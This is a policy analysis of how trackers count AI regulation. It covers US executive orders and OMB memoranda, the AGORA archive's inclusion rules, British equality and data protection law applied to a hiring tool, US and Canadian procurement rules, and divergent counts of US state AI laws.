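| Action | Published in 2025 | What it did | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on access to sensitive personal data (Justice) | 8 January | Prohibited or restricted transfers of Americans' bulk data to certain countries | Adds |
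| Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (Commerce) | 15 January | Extended export licensing for advanced chips and some model weights | Adds, until its rescission in May |
| Order on AI infrastructure | 17 January | Opened federal land to data centres, with conditions for the companies leasing it | Neither |
| Order on removing barriers | 31 January | Told agencies to undo actions taken under Biden's order | Removes |
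| Order on AI education | 28 April | Set up a task force, a student competition and teacher training | Neither |
| Order on exporting the American "AI technology stack" | 28 July | Offered diplomatic and financial support to exporters | Neither |
| Order on a national policy framework | 16 December | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Removes |

Two of the seven add duties, two remove them, and three do neither. Both that add duties date from the last two weeks of the Biden administration. The Trump administration withdrew one of them, the diffusion rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. That leaves the data rule, which covers transfers of personal data whether or not anyone uses the data for AI.

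Some of these classifications are debatable. The infrastructure order required leaseholders to meet standards on clean energy, cybersecurity and labour, so someone who counts conditions on a voluntary lease as duties would move it into the first group. The two orders in the "removes" group are there because of their aims, since neither lifted a duty from a company on the day it was signed. The earlier revocation had already ended the reporting requirement, and state laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or a legislature repeals them. Five or six of the seven would neither impose nor remove duties if classified only by their immediate legal effect.

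The share of the 58 federal actions that added duties could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 51 did, to 91%, if all of them did. Stanford HAI chose the seven to illustrate the year, so they can't be used to estimate the proportions among the rest. A tracker could easily fix this by recording whether each action adds or removes duties, as well as counting it.

### "No laws or regulations"

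*Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a January 2026 report, seems to contradict the AI Index completely. It states that the US federal government has "no laws or regulations" that currently cover AI systems such as agents and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The report's definition of hard law includes regulations and policies that the executive branch adopts, so a narrow definition of law doesn't explain the difference.

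Stanford HAI counts official actions related to AI, whatever they do and whomever they address, while the interoperability report compares the United States with the EU and finds no federal equivalent of the AI Act. An order on AI education, or one telling agencies to withdraw rules, therefore adds to Stanford HAI's count but is not an equivalent of the AI Act. The interoperability team also stopped updating its report in October 2025, after the diffusion rule was dropped and before the December order on state laws.

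Read literally, though, the sentence is too strong, because the Take It Down Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both reach some uses of AI. It would be more defensible to say that no federal law or regulation was written specifically to control how developers build and release large language models. Even that was less true while Biden's order was in force. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes the order as policies on the government's own use of AI, whereas Alanoca and co-authors counted it as binding on developers. Two careful teams could reach these different readings by emphasising different parts of the order.

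### The American position in late 2026

Federal policy moved back towards some oversight of advanced models during 2026, without a new statute. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to build a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners.

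The access is voluntary, and the section rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. The order therefore adds duties for officials and none for developers, although its opening paragraph praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on the industry. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found some of the order's tasks similar to those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. A classification based on rhetoric would count the order as removing rules, but its content neither adds nor removes rules for developers.

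Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the US order as adopted, and AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* marks it as enacted. Both labels are accurate, but a count of "enacted" documents would give a voluntary scheme the same weight as a Chinese measure that can be used to shut down a service.

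On 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the legal definition stays the same for now and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. A tracker that searches federal documents only for "artificial intelligence" could therefore miss new ones and show a false decline in regulation. Counts of statutes should not be affected unless Congress adopts the new term.

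The White House presented an accord with AI companies on the same day. The vice president welcomed it as a sign that the administration prefers working with these companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Congress had produced little by then. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

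By early December it had become harder to tell voluntary measures from compulsory ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, one still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department able to block dangerous models. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. They write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

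If companies comply by agreement, that deadline is soft law, which only the widest of the five definitions includes. If it rests on a legal power, it is an executive rule and counts under the third definition and every later one. A count of statutes excludes it in both cases, though it may be the strongest federal demand on AI developers since Biden's reporting requirement.

### Which country is ahead

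Claims about a race between China and the United States depend heavily on these choices. The United States leads by 25 to 1 in number of statutes, but China was first to impose binding national duties written for AI providers. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, while Biden's reporting requirement came in an October 2023 executive order and ended when that order was revoked. The count of 58 American regulations can't settle which country leads, because nobody has applied the same method to China's ministries.

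The idea of a race to deregulate is also weak. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's AI website, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". That race is between industries, and the administration treats rules mostly as a handicap. If China were responding in kind, one would expect its ministries to be cutting regulatory duties, but they introduced labelling requirements in 2025 and the rules on AI companions in 2026.

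This is fairly good evidence against a two-sided race to the bottom, but it isn't conclusive, because competitive pressure can also stop a government from adopting a rule, and trackers of enacted texts don't record that. China's cabinet, the State Council, put a draft AI law on its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but no such law has followed. Fear of falling behind the United States may be one reason, but drafting difficulties or a preference for ministry rules would also explain it.

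Rivalry with China has also led the United States to add rules. The two highlighted actions that created duties in 2025, on bulk data and on exports of chips and model weights, were largely meant to keep those things from reaching China. Competition with China therefore appears to increase American regulation if a tracker counts export and data controls, but to reduce it if the tracker counts only safety duties on developers.

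## Older and sectoral law in the AGORA archive and in Britain

China's ministry measures and most of the American orders mention AI, so someone compiling a list can find them. Older and sectoral law often doesn't mention it, and anyone who counts such law, as under the fourth of the five definitions, has to decide how much to include. AGORA sets a narrow limit, for stated reasons, and leaves out the kind of law that Britain, which has no general AI statute, relies on.

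### How AGORA decides what belongs

AGORA's inclusion rule, that an instrument must address AI "directly and substantively", leaves a lot to judgement. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes the written instructions that narrow it. An instrument fails the "substantively" test if it mentions AI only in passing, only in the findings that open an American bill, or only in the explanatory text published with a new regulation. A text on machine learning, algorithmic decisions or self-driving cars can qualify without the phrase "artificial intelligence", so AGORA avoids the main weakness of the keyword search behind the 2025 AI Index.

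The word "directly" excludes far more, because it generally rules out older laws not tailored to AI. Arnold and colleagues give the example of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race or sex. AGORA excludes the Act itself but would include a regulation or guidance document that applies it to racially discriminatory AI.

The Civil Rights Act makes the discrimination unlawful, and the guidance only explains how. AGORA can gain an entry when an agency issues such guidance and can mark that entry "defunct" when the agency withdraws it, but the employer's duty under the Act stays the same. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, and the Act still binds employers who use AI.

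Arnold and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that older general law is "potentially unbounded" and that people can dispute whether any particular law applies to AI. These are good reasons for an archive to set a limit. They also concede that AGORA cannot replace careful analysis of the rules for a particular sector or use, and people who cite its totals should repeat that caveat.

AGORA is much less strict about legal force. Its entries include Ghana's national AI strategy and AI companies' pledges. It matches none of the five definitions because it includes much of the soft law that the fifth adds but little of the older law that the fourth adds.

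Once an instrument is in the archive, annotators read it and decide which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover the risks and harms an instrument addresses, the methods it uses (such as audits or disclosure), its incentives for compliance, and the sectors it concerns. A second annotator reviews each decision. To test the system, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 instruments to two separate pairs of annotators. Agreement averaged 91.4 out of 100 on Guilford's g and 0.83 out of 1 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance. The lowest AC1 score for any code was 0.43.

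The correction matters because most codes don't apply to most instruments. The median instrument had eight of the 77 codes. Two annotators who each chose eight codes, with none in common, would still agree on the other 61 because both had left them out. A corrected score of 0.83 is good, but the test covered only the codes. A single annotator decides whether an instrument enters the archive, and nobody has tested that judgement, which matters more to anyone who cites AGORA's totals.

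### What the archive holds

In July 2024 AGORA had 168 fully annotated instruments, of which 140 (83%) were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that runs the archive, reported in *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) that AGORA held more than 1,000 documents by June 2026, including 67 added in the previous four months.

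The collection is still mostly American. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a language model to classify AGORA's documents, describes them as mainly federal, in English and not representative of the world. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that the US Congress had issued more than half of them. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA aims to include every federal law and regulation enacted or proposed since 2020, but collects state and foreign documents ad hoc.

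The share of countries with no entry in AGORA therefore does not measure a governance gap. Ghana's strategy dates from October 2023, but the observatory highlighted it among its additions in June 2026. A researcher who searched the archive a year earlier might have concluded that Ghana had no AI policy.

### One defence act, thirty-seven entries

Stanford HAI counts the annual US defence authorisation act as one law. AGORA calls such laws, which cover many unrelated subjects, "packages" and lists each distinct AI section as a separate document.

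The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 AGORA documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the five defence authorisation acts, and the remaining 36 come from 19 other laws.

| Laws enacted January 2020 to March 2025 | AGORA documents | Whole laws |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation acts | 111 | 5 |
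| Other laws | 36 | 19 |
| Total | 147 | 24 |
| Share from defence authorisation acts | 76% | 21% |

Congress's AI lawmaking comes to 147 documents in AGORA, or 24 laws. The choice of unit also changes what Congress appears to have focused on. Three-quarters of the documents come from defence acts, but four-fifths of the laws have nothing to do with the defence budget. The observatory concludes that, contrary to the usual view, Congress has enacted many AI-related laws and provisions. That is true of provisions but much less obvious for laws.

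The next defence act, which became law in December 2025, contains 37 AI-related sections, by the Emerging Technology Observatory's count. Adding only this act raises AGORA's total from 147 to 184, or by 25%, but raises the number of whole laws from 24 to 25, or by 4%. A reader could therefore conclude that AI lawmaking surged or that it barely grew, depending on which count they used.

Splitting packages reveals rules that a count of whole laws hides. For example, one section of the new act requires the Defense Department to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it on defence contracts. However, most of the eight sections that the observatory summarises give tasks to officials. One sets up a committee on advanced AI, another allows a data programme at embassies, and a third creates a working group on the small-drone industry. Besides the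 DeepSeek ban, only one clearly restricts private parties, by letting the Treasury prohibit Americans from making certain investments in AI and other technologies abroad.

The method also gives higher counts to countries that scatter AI provisions across large laws. AGORA lists a statute wholly about AI as one document, however long it is. The EU's AI Act, with its 113 articles, would count once, while a single American defence act accounts for 37 documents. AGORA's data include a field for documents that apply mainly to government, so users could filter out most of the committees, though few people who quote a total are likely to do so.

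### Where older law is thickest

Leaving out older law distorts the picture most in the sectors with the most older law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* compared the sectors mentioned in 684 federal documents from AGORA, including proposals, with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to AI risks. The typical expert rated finance "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but only 93 of the documents (14%) mention it. Health care appears in 170 (25%) and national security in 415 (61%). Finance and health care had the largest mismatch between vulnerability and coverage.

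Finance and medicine are also among the most heavily regulated sectors in the American economy, under laws that AGORA excludes. The study acknowledges this and does not claim that either sector lacks adequate rules, but says general law may still miss problems specific to AI, such as decisions that nobody can explain. That may well be right, but a dataset that excludes general law cannot show it. Officials can use a count like this to choose which sectors to examine, but somebody then has to read the older statutes.

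### A hiring tool in Britain

Britain is a good place to do that reading because, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), it relies on existing law and regulators in fields such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. Most of the regulators' mandates predate general-purpose AI.

Suppose a British retailer buys software that scores job applications. The supplier trained the software on the retailer's past hires, who were mostly men, and the software sends 30 of every 100 male applicants to interview but only 18 of every 100 female applicants.

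The Equality Act 2010 already forbids this unless the retailer can justify it. Section 39 covers how employers decide whom to hire. Under section 19, a practice that applies to everyone but puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination, unless the employer shows that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Intent is irrelevant, and compensation has no upper limit. The applicant also doesn't have to explain the software, which makes it easier to bring a claim over an opaque algorithm. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a civil service test that ethnic minority and older candidates failed more often, the Supreme Court held that claimants need not prove why a practice disadvantages their group.

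Data protection law applies too, because the tool processes personal data. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's privacy regulation, requires the retailer to assess the impact before any processing likely to be high-risk. If no human is meaningfully involved in a rejection, the applicant can contest it and ask for a human review. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

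Consumer law matters less because a job applicant isn't the retailer's customer. Its rules on unfair trading would mostly apply to a recruitment website that made misleading claims to job seekers. If the supplier falsely advertised the tool to employers as free of bias, separate rules on misleading business advertising would apply.

An AI-specific statute would mainly add duties that the supplier must meet before the sale. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, which requires the supplier to check its training data for bias, document the system and provide for human oversight. But the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* explains. Until then, a woman rejected by such a tool in Paris relies mostly on discrimination and data protection law, much as she would in London. Under the narrowest definition, the EU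 has AI regulation and Britain has none, but this currently makes little difference to the applicant.

### The holes in older law

Critics of the British approach have three good points, and the hiring tool illustrates each of them.

First, applicants struggle to find evidence. Section 136 of the Equality Act shifts the burden of proof to the employer only once the claimant has shown facts from which a court could infer discrimination. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), about a postman whom Royal Mail had rejected for more than 30 other jobs, the Supreme Court confirmed that the claimant must prove those first facts. A rejected applicant sees her own result but not the figures of 30 and 18. Data protection law entitles her to her own data but not to other applicants' scores. Under *Essop* she doesn't have to explain the pattern, but she still has to find evidence of it.

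Older law also acts mostly after the harm. The UK GDPR does require an impact assessment before deployment, so the critics overstate the point if they say that there is no earlier duty. The Equality Act also requires public bodies to consider equality in everything they do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A private retailer has no such equality duty. Its impact assessment is usually unpublished, and no regulator has to approve it before the tool goes live.

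The third gap concerns developers. The Equality Act mainly binds employers, though it also covers suppliers who knowingly help them discriminate. Data protection law applies to developers more broadly. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office reported on its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools, and made almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. But neither law does much to regulate a company that trained the general-purpose model underneath the tool and never handled an application. The EU has had duties for such companies since August 2025, and the European Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later.

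Defenders of the British approach can reply that discrimination is equally unlawful whether a manager or a machine makes the decision, and that a separate AI statute would duplicate rules courts already understand. This is fairly persuasive for hiring. The evidence problem is serious, but Parliament could solve it by amending equality law to make employers publish pass rates, without mentioning AI. The argument fails for harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, where the question is what a developer must do before release and there is no rejected applicant to bring a claim.

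### Two trackers, two Britains

A tracker of comprehensive AI statutes shows no AI regulation in Britain. One that lists sectoral law would have at least one entry for each of the five fields that Business Quarter names. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition is in between, with six AI-related statutes. Relying on the first tracker would be an expensive mistake for a company that sells hiring software in Britain, but that tracker is much more accurate for a developer of frontier models.

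The longer list has the problem that worried Arnold and colleagues. Contract, negligence and copyright law also apply to AI, so a compiler could keep adding laws almost indefinitely. A workable limit would be to count a technology-neutral law once a court or regulator has applied it to an AI system. That would include the Equality Act because of the South Wales Police case and the UK GDPR because of the recruitment audits. It would miss laws that nobody has yet applied to AI, but two compilers could reach the same total.

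A tracker limited to AI-specific law can also miss deregulation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK GDPR to let companies make decisions without human involvement on more legal grounds than before, as long as they provide safeguards such as human review. Britain had no AI law to repeal, but this change loosened its rules for automated hiring.

### Britain's plans

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but introduced no bill to impose them in 2025. Its measures that year were narrower, such as the plans it announced in February to outlaw AI tools for generating child sexual abuse images.

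The government wavered in 2026. In September a spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By December it had decided to seek international agreement first, through its 2027 presidency of the G20, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A few days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

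Yet the government had already proposed something close to one. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause, added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the bill with that clause, Stanford HAI would probably add one law to Britain's total, and AGORA would list the clause by itself under its method. A tracker of comprehensive AI statutes would still show none, even though ministers would have direct powers over the developers that older law barely reaches.

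## Procurement rules in the United States and Canada

A government can set terms for AI companies without passing a law about them by buying only from companies that accept its conditions. Usually, a central body with legal authority over government departments, such as a budget office, requires them to put certain terms in their contracts. The terms bind a company only once it signs, so they don't apply to companies that never sell to the government. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may owe money.

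Other rules set out how government departments must test and supervise AI, whoever made it, and require little of the supplier. The fourth of the five definitions includes both kinds of rule.

### Rules for American agencies

On 3 April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which covers how agencies use AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding benefit claims and identifying criminal suspects.

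An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, and offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to do all this, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

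Small pilots are exempt from the requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

On paper, people rejected by software for federal jobs have protections that a private retailer's applicants lack. But federal applicants can't enforce those protections through OMB's memorandum, because OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public.

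The core of these duties remained after the change of president. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which this one replaced, also required agencies to stop using AI that failed minimum safeguards. A tracker that recorded only the repeal would show deregulation, even though much of the old policy continued.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on purchasing, carries some of these duties into contracts that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025. The contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent, let the agency monitor and test the system regularly, and make it easier to switch suppliers. Agencies that run their own tests should use data that the supplier can't see. OMB set no special penalty for suppliers, so agencies rely on ordinary contract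 remedies. National security systems are exempt, as are common products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

Both memoranda follow from acts of Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act directed OMB to develop a way to align contracts with that guidance. Both acts are statutes that address AI, so they meet the second definition, although they affect private companies mainly through contracts.

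### From a neutrality order to a contract clause

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, uses federal purchasing to influence the output of AI models. It requires agencies to buy only large language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing the model if the agency terminates the contract because the vendor breached these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time.

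The order also required OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). Much of the duty is therefore a transparency requirement.

The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training, risks or test results (known as a model, system or data card), resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests and any changes made to comply with another government's regulation. A developer that had changed a model to comply with the EU's AI Act might have to disclose that to a US agency.

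The guidance advises agencies to label these terms as material to payment so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The label may also expose vendors to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

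Hickok (2026) criticised OMB in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. The second criticism seems fair, because agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable" and face a firm deadline only when they extend a contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has since turned these policies into a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), allowed only American AI, gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred a system from refusing a task because of the vendor's own policies. The last term would have overridden the limits that AI companies place on how customers use their models. GSA dropped it from the second draft, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA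 Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for models from American companies.

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to the revised AI clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA) (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then made further changes, removing most of the wording about bias and ideology (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It does not cover AI that contractors use only internally.

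The U.S. General Services Administration's AI contract clause requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours and overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or increases its bias. The government can run its own tests and suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for removing the model at 25% of the order's value.

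### Canada's directive

Canada's AI bill never became law, but federal departments have had binding rules on automated decisions for years. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, sets them in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the rules apply to software that makes or supports decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. They cover systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones it has significantly modified since.

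The directive does not cover some large institutions. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own governing statute, and the Canadian Armed Forces as excluded, although the directive does cover the defence department. An automated decision about a Canadian's taxes may therefore not be subject to rules that would apply to a decision about a benefit.

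Before putting a system into service, a department must fill in a questionnaire and publish the results. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the department's duties.

| Level | Expected effect on people | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
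|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Software may decide | No special approval |
| 2 | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may decide | No special approval |
| 3 | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| 4 | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

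A good score on the second set of questions can lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the system's risk score. Level 3 starts just above 50%, so this reduction would move a system that scores 55% down to level 2, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Departments answer the questions about their own systems, which gives them a reason to be generous. Publication and expert review are the main checks on their answers. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviewers from universities, advocacy groups and other governments, but also from outside companies.

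The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. The directive affects suppliers indirectly, because a department that licenses proprietary software must keep the right to examine and test it, and to let outside auditors do so, which means writing that right into the contract.

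If a department breaches the directive, the Treasury Board can take administrative measures under the Financial Administration Act. The supplier faces no fine, and the person affected receives no automatic compensation. The directive is still in use, and the Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to consult it before they adopt AI.

### One memorandum in several trackers

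Trackers that include these texts classify their targets differently. The AGORA archive includes Canada's directive, OMB's purchasing memorandum and the neutrality order. It marks the memorandum and the order as applying mainly to government, yet its summary of the order includes a requirement that developers not deliberately encode partisan judgements. A researcher who used the mark to filter out documents about minor committees would also lose the order.

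Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order M-25-22 on AI acquisition governance* classifies the same purchasing memorandum as public procurement but lists the regulated activity as "ML and AI development". Both labels are defensible, since the memorandum is addressed to agencies and affects the companies that supply them. AGORA's code for instruments that use access to business opportunities as an incentive is a better way to find such texts, because it identifies how the rule works.

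Dates in policy databases can also mislead researchers. Digital Policy Alert already lists the December guidance as revoked on 11 December 2027, the day it is due to expire. Anyone counting revocations by year could record this as deregulation, although no official has decided to revoke the guidance. The OECD's Policy Navigator also lists the purchasing memorandum, but its entry, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), dates from 6 May 2026, thirteen months after OMB issued the text, so an earlier search would have missed it.

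The GSA clause is even harder to find. GSA published its second draft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It issued the final version in a memo on a government purchasing website, as a "class deviation", which departs from GSA's usual purchasing regulations and can take effect before formal rulemaking. A tracker that relied on the Federal Register could therefore list the proposal and miss the binding clause.

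Some collections of AI laws exclude rules on governments' own use of AI, including procurement rules. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for example, limits its tracker of American state AI laws to bills on the private sector. According to the AI Index, comparable data on AI procurement preferences across countries are limited, so the share of countries without procurement rules is not yet known.

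### Whether purchasing rules should count

One argument for not counting procurement rules as AI regulation is that a government choosing its own software is managing its own affairs, as a company does. The American texts support this view. Both April memoranda exclude agencies' rules on how people outside government use AI, and Trump wrote in the neutrality order that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". Unlike a statute, procurement terms also bind only the vendors that accept them.

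The argument for counting procurement rules as AI regulation is that a few companies build the leading models and sell them to both governments and private customers. If a developer changes how it trains a model to win federal contracts, the change affects everyone who uses that model.

Whether procurement terms change a developer's public product depends on how the developer complies. It could add instructions for government users only and leave its public product alone. GSA's first draft expressly did not require retraining to meet the ban on refusals, and the order lets vendors satisfy much of the neutrality principle through disclosure. The companies' objections show that they expected the terms to be a burden, but not that any of them changed a public model, so the argument about shared developers is plausible but unproven.

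American courts have considered in labour law cases whether a government's purchasing conditions count as regulation. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because using purchases to punish conduct amounted to regulation. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), it let a state agency require a labour agreement on its own construction project. These rulings concern when federal law overrides state action and don't bind anyone who compiles a tracker. They still suggest a useful distinction between conditions on what a government is buying, which look like management, and conditions on a supplier's wider behaviour, which look like regulation.

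By that test, a ban on training models with agency data counts as management. The neutrality principle is closer to regulation because it concerns how developers build models they may also sell to others. Most of Canada's directive would count as management.

But the test ignores the people about whom governments make decisions. If software refuses someone's benefit claim, they cannot take it to another government, and Canada's directive gives them a published assessment, an explanation and a way to challenge the result. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes OMB's memoranda as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow. Rules on government use should therefore count when measuring how well the public is protected from AI, but they should count as duties on AI companies only if the contracts bind those companies.

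The distinction matters for American states. The December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws also called for a federal bill that would override many of them but exempt states' own procurement and use of AI. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* told contractors that the order would reduce the number of different state rules they face. That may not be true for companies that sell to state governments, because a state that lost its AI statute could still write some of the same duties into its contracts. A tracker of private-sector bills would record the lost statute but not the contract terms.

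## How many AI laws the US states have

Most American lawmaking on AI happens in the states, because Congress has not passed a general AI statute. Published counts of the state AI laws passed in 2025 range from 20 to 219, and counts of the bills introduced that year range from 210 to 1,208. People who want a federal ban on state AI laws usually quote bill counts from the top of that range.

The cumulative totals don't agree either. The fifty state figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index add up to 416 AI laws since 2016, ranging from none in Missouri and Rhode Island to 62 in California. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 271 "major actions" on AI by the end of 2025, including 38 in California, and the 271 include regulations and executive orders as well as laws.

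### Seven counts of one year

*2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for business clients, counts whatever those clients regard as AI policy, including study committees, school budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, uses a much narrower definition. It covers bills that could affect companies, and leaves out those that mention AI only in passing or that deal with criminal law, elections, housing or public education.

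Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) took the data for *How different states are approaching AI* from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They published no rule for which laws to include, though they warn in a footnote that trackers use different criteria. Stanford HAI counted state laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", although it had just stopped using that kind of search for national laws. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose figures appear in Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), counts laws on data centres separately.

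*More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) draws on the list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' association. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, keeps a separate list.

| Source | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws enacted | Counted up to | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
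| MultiState | 1,136 | 136, of which 26 put duties on private developers or deployers | 21 November | Anything related to AI, broadly defined |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210, in 42 states | 20 (about 9%) | September | Bills that could affect companies |
| Dawson and colleagues | 260 | 22 | 27 June | Measures "related to AI" |
| Stanford HAI | not counted | 150 | end of year | Enacted text contains "artificial intelligence" |
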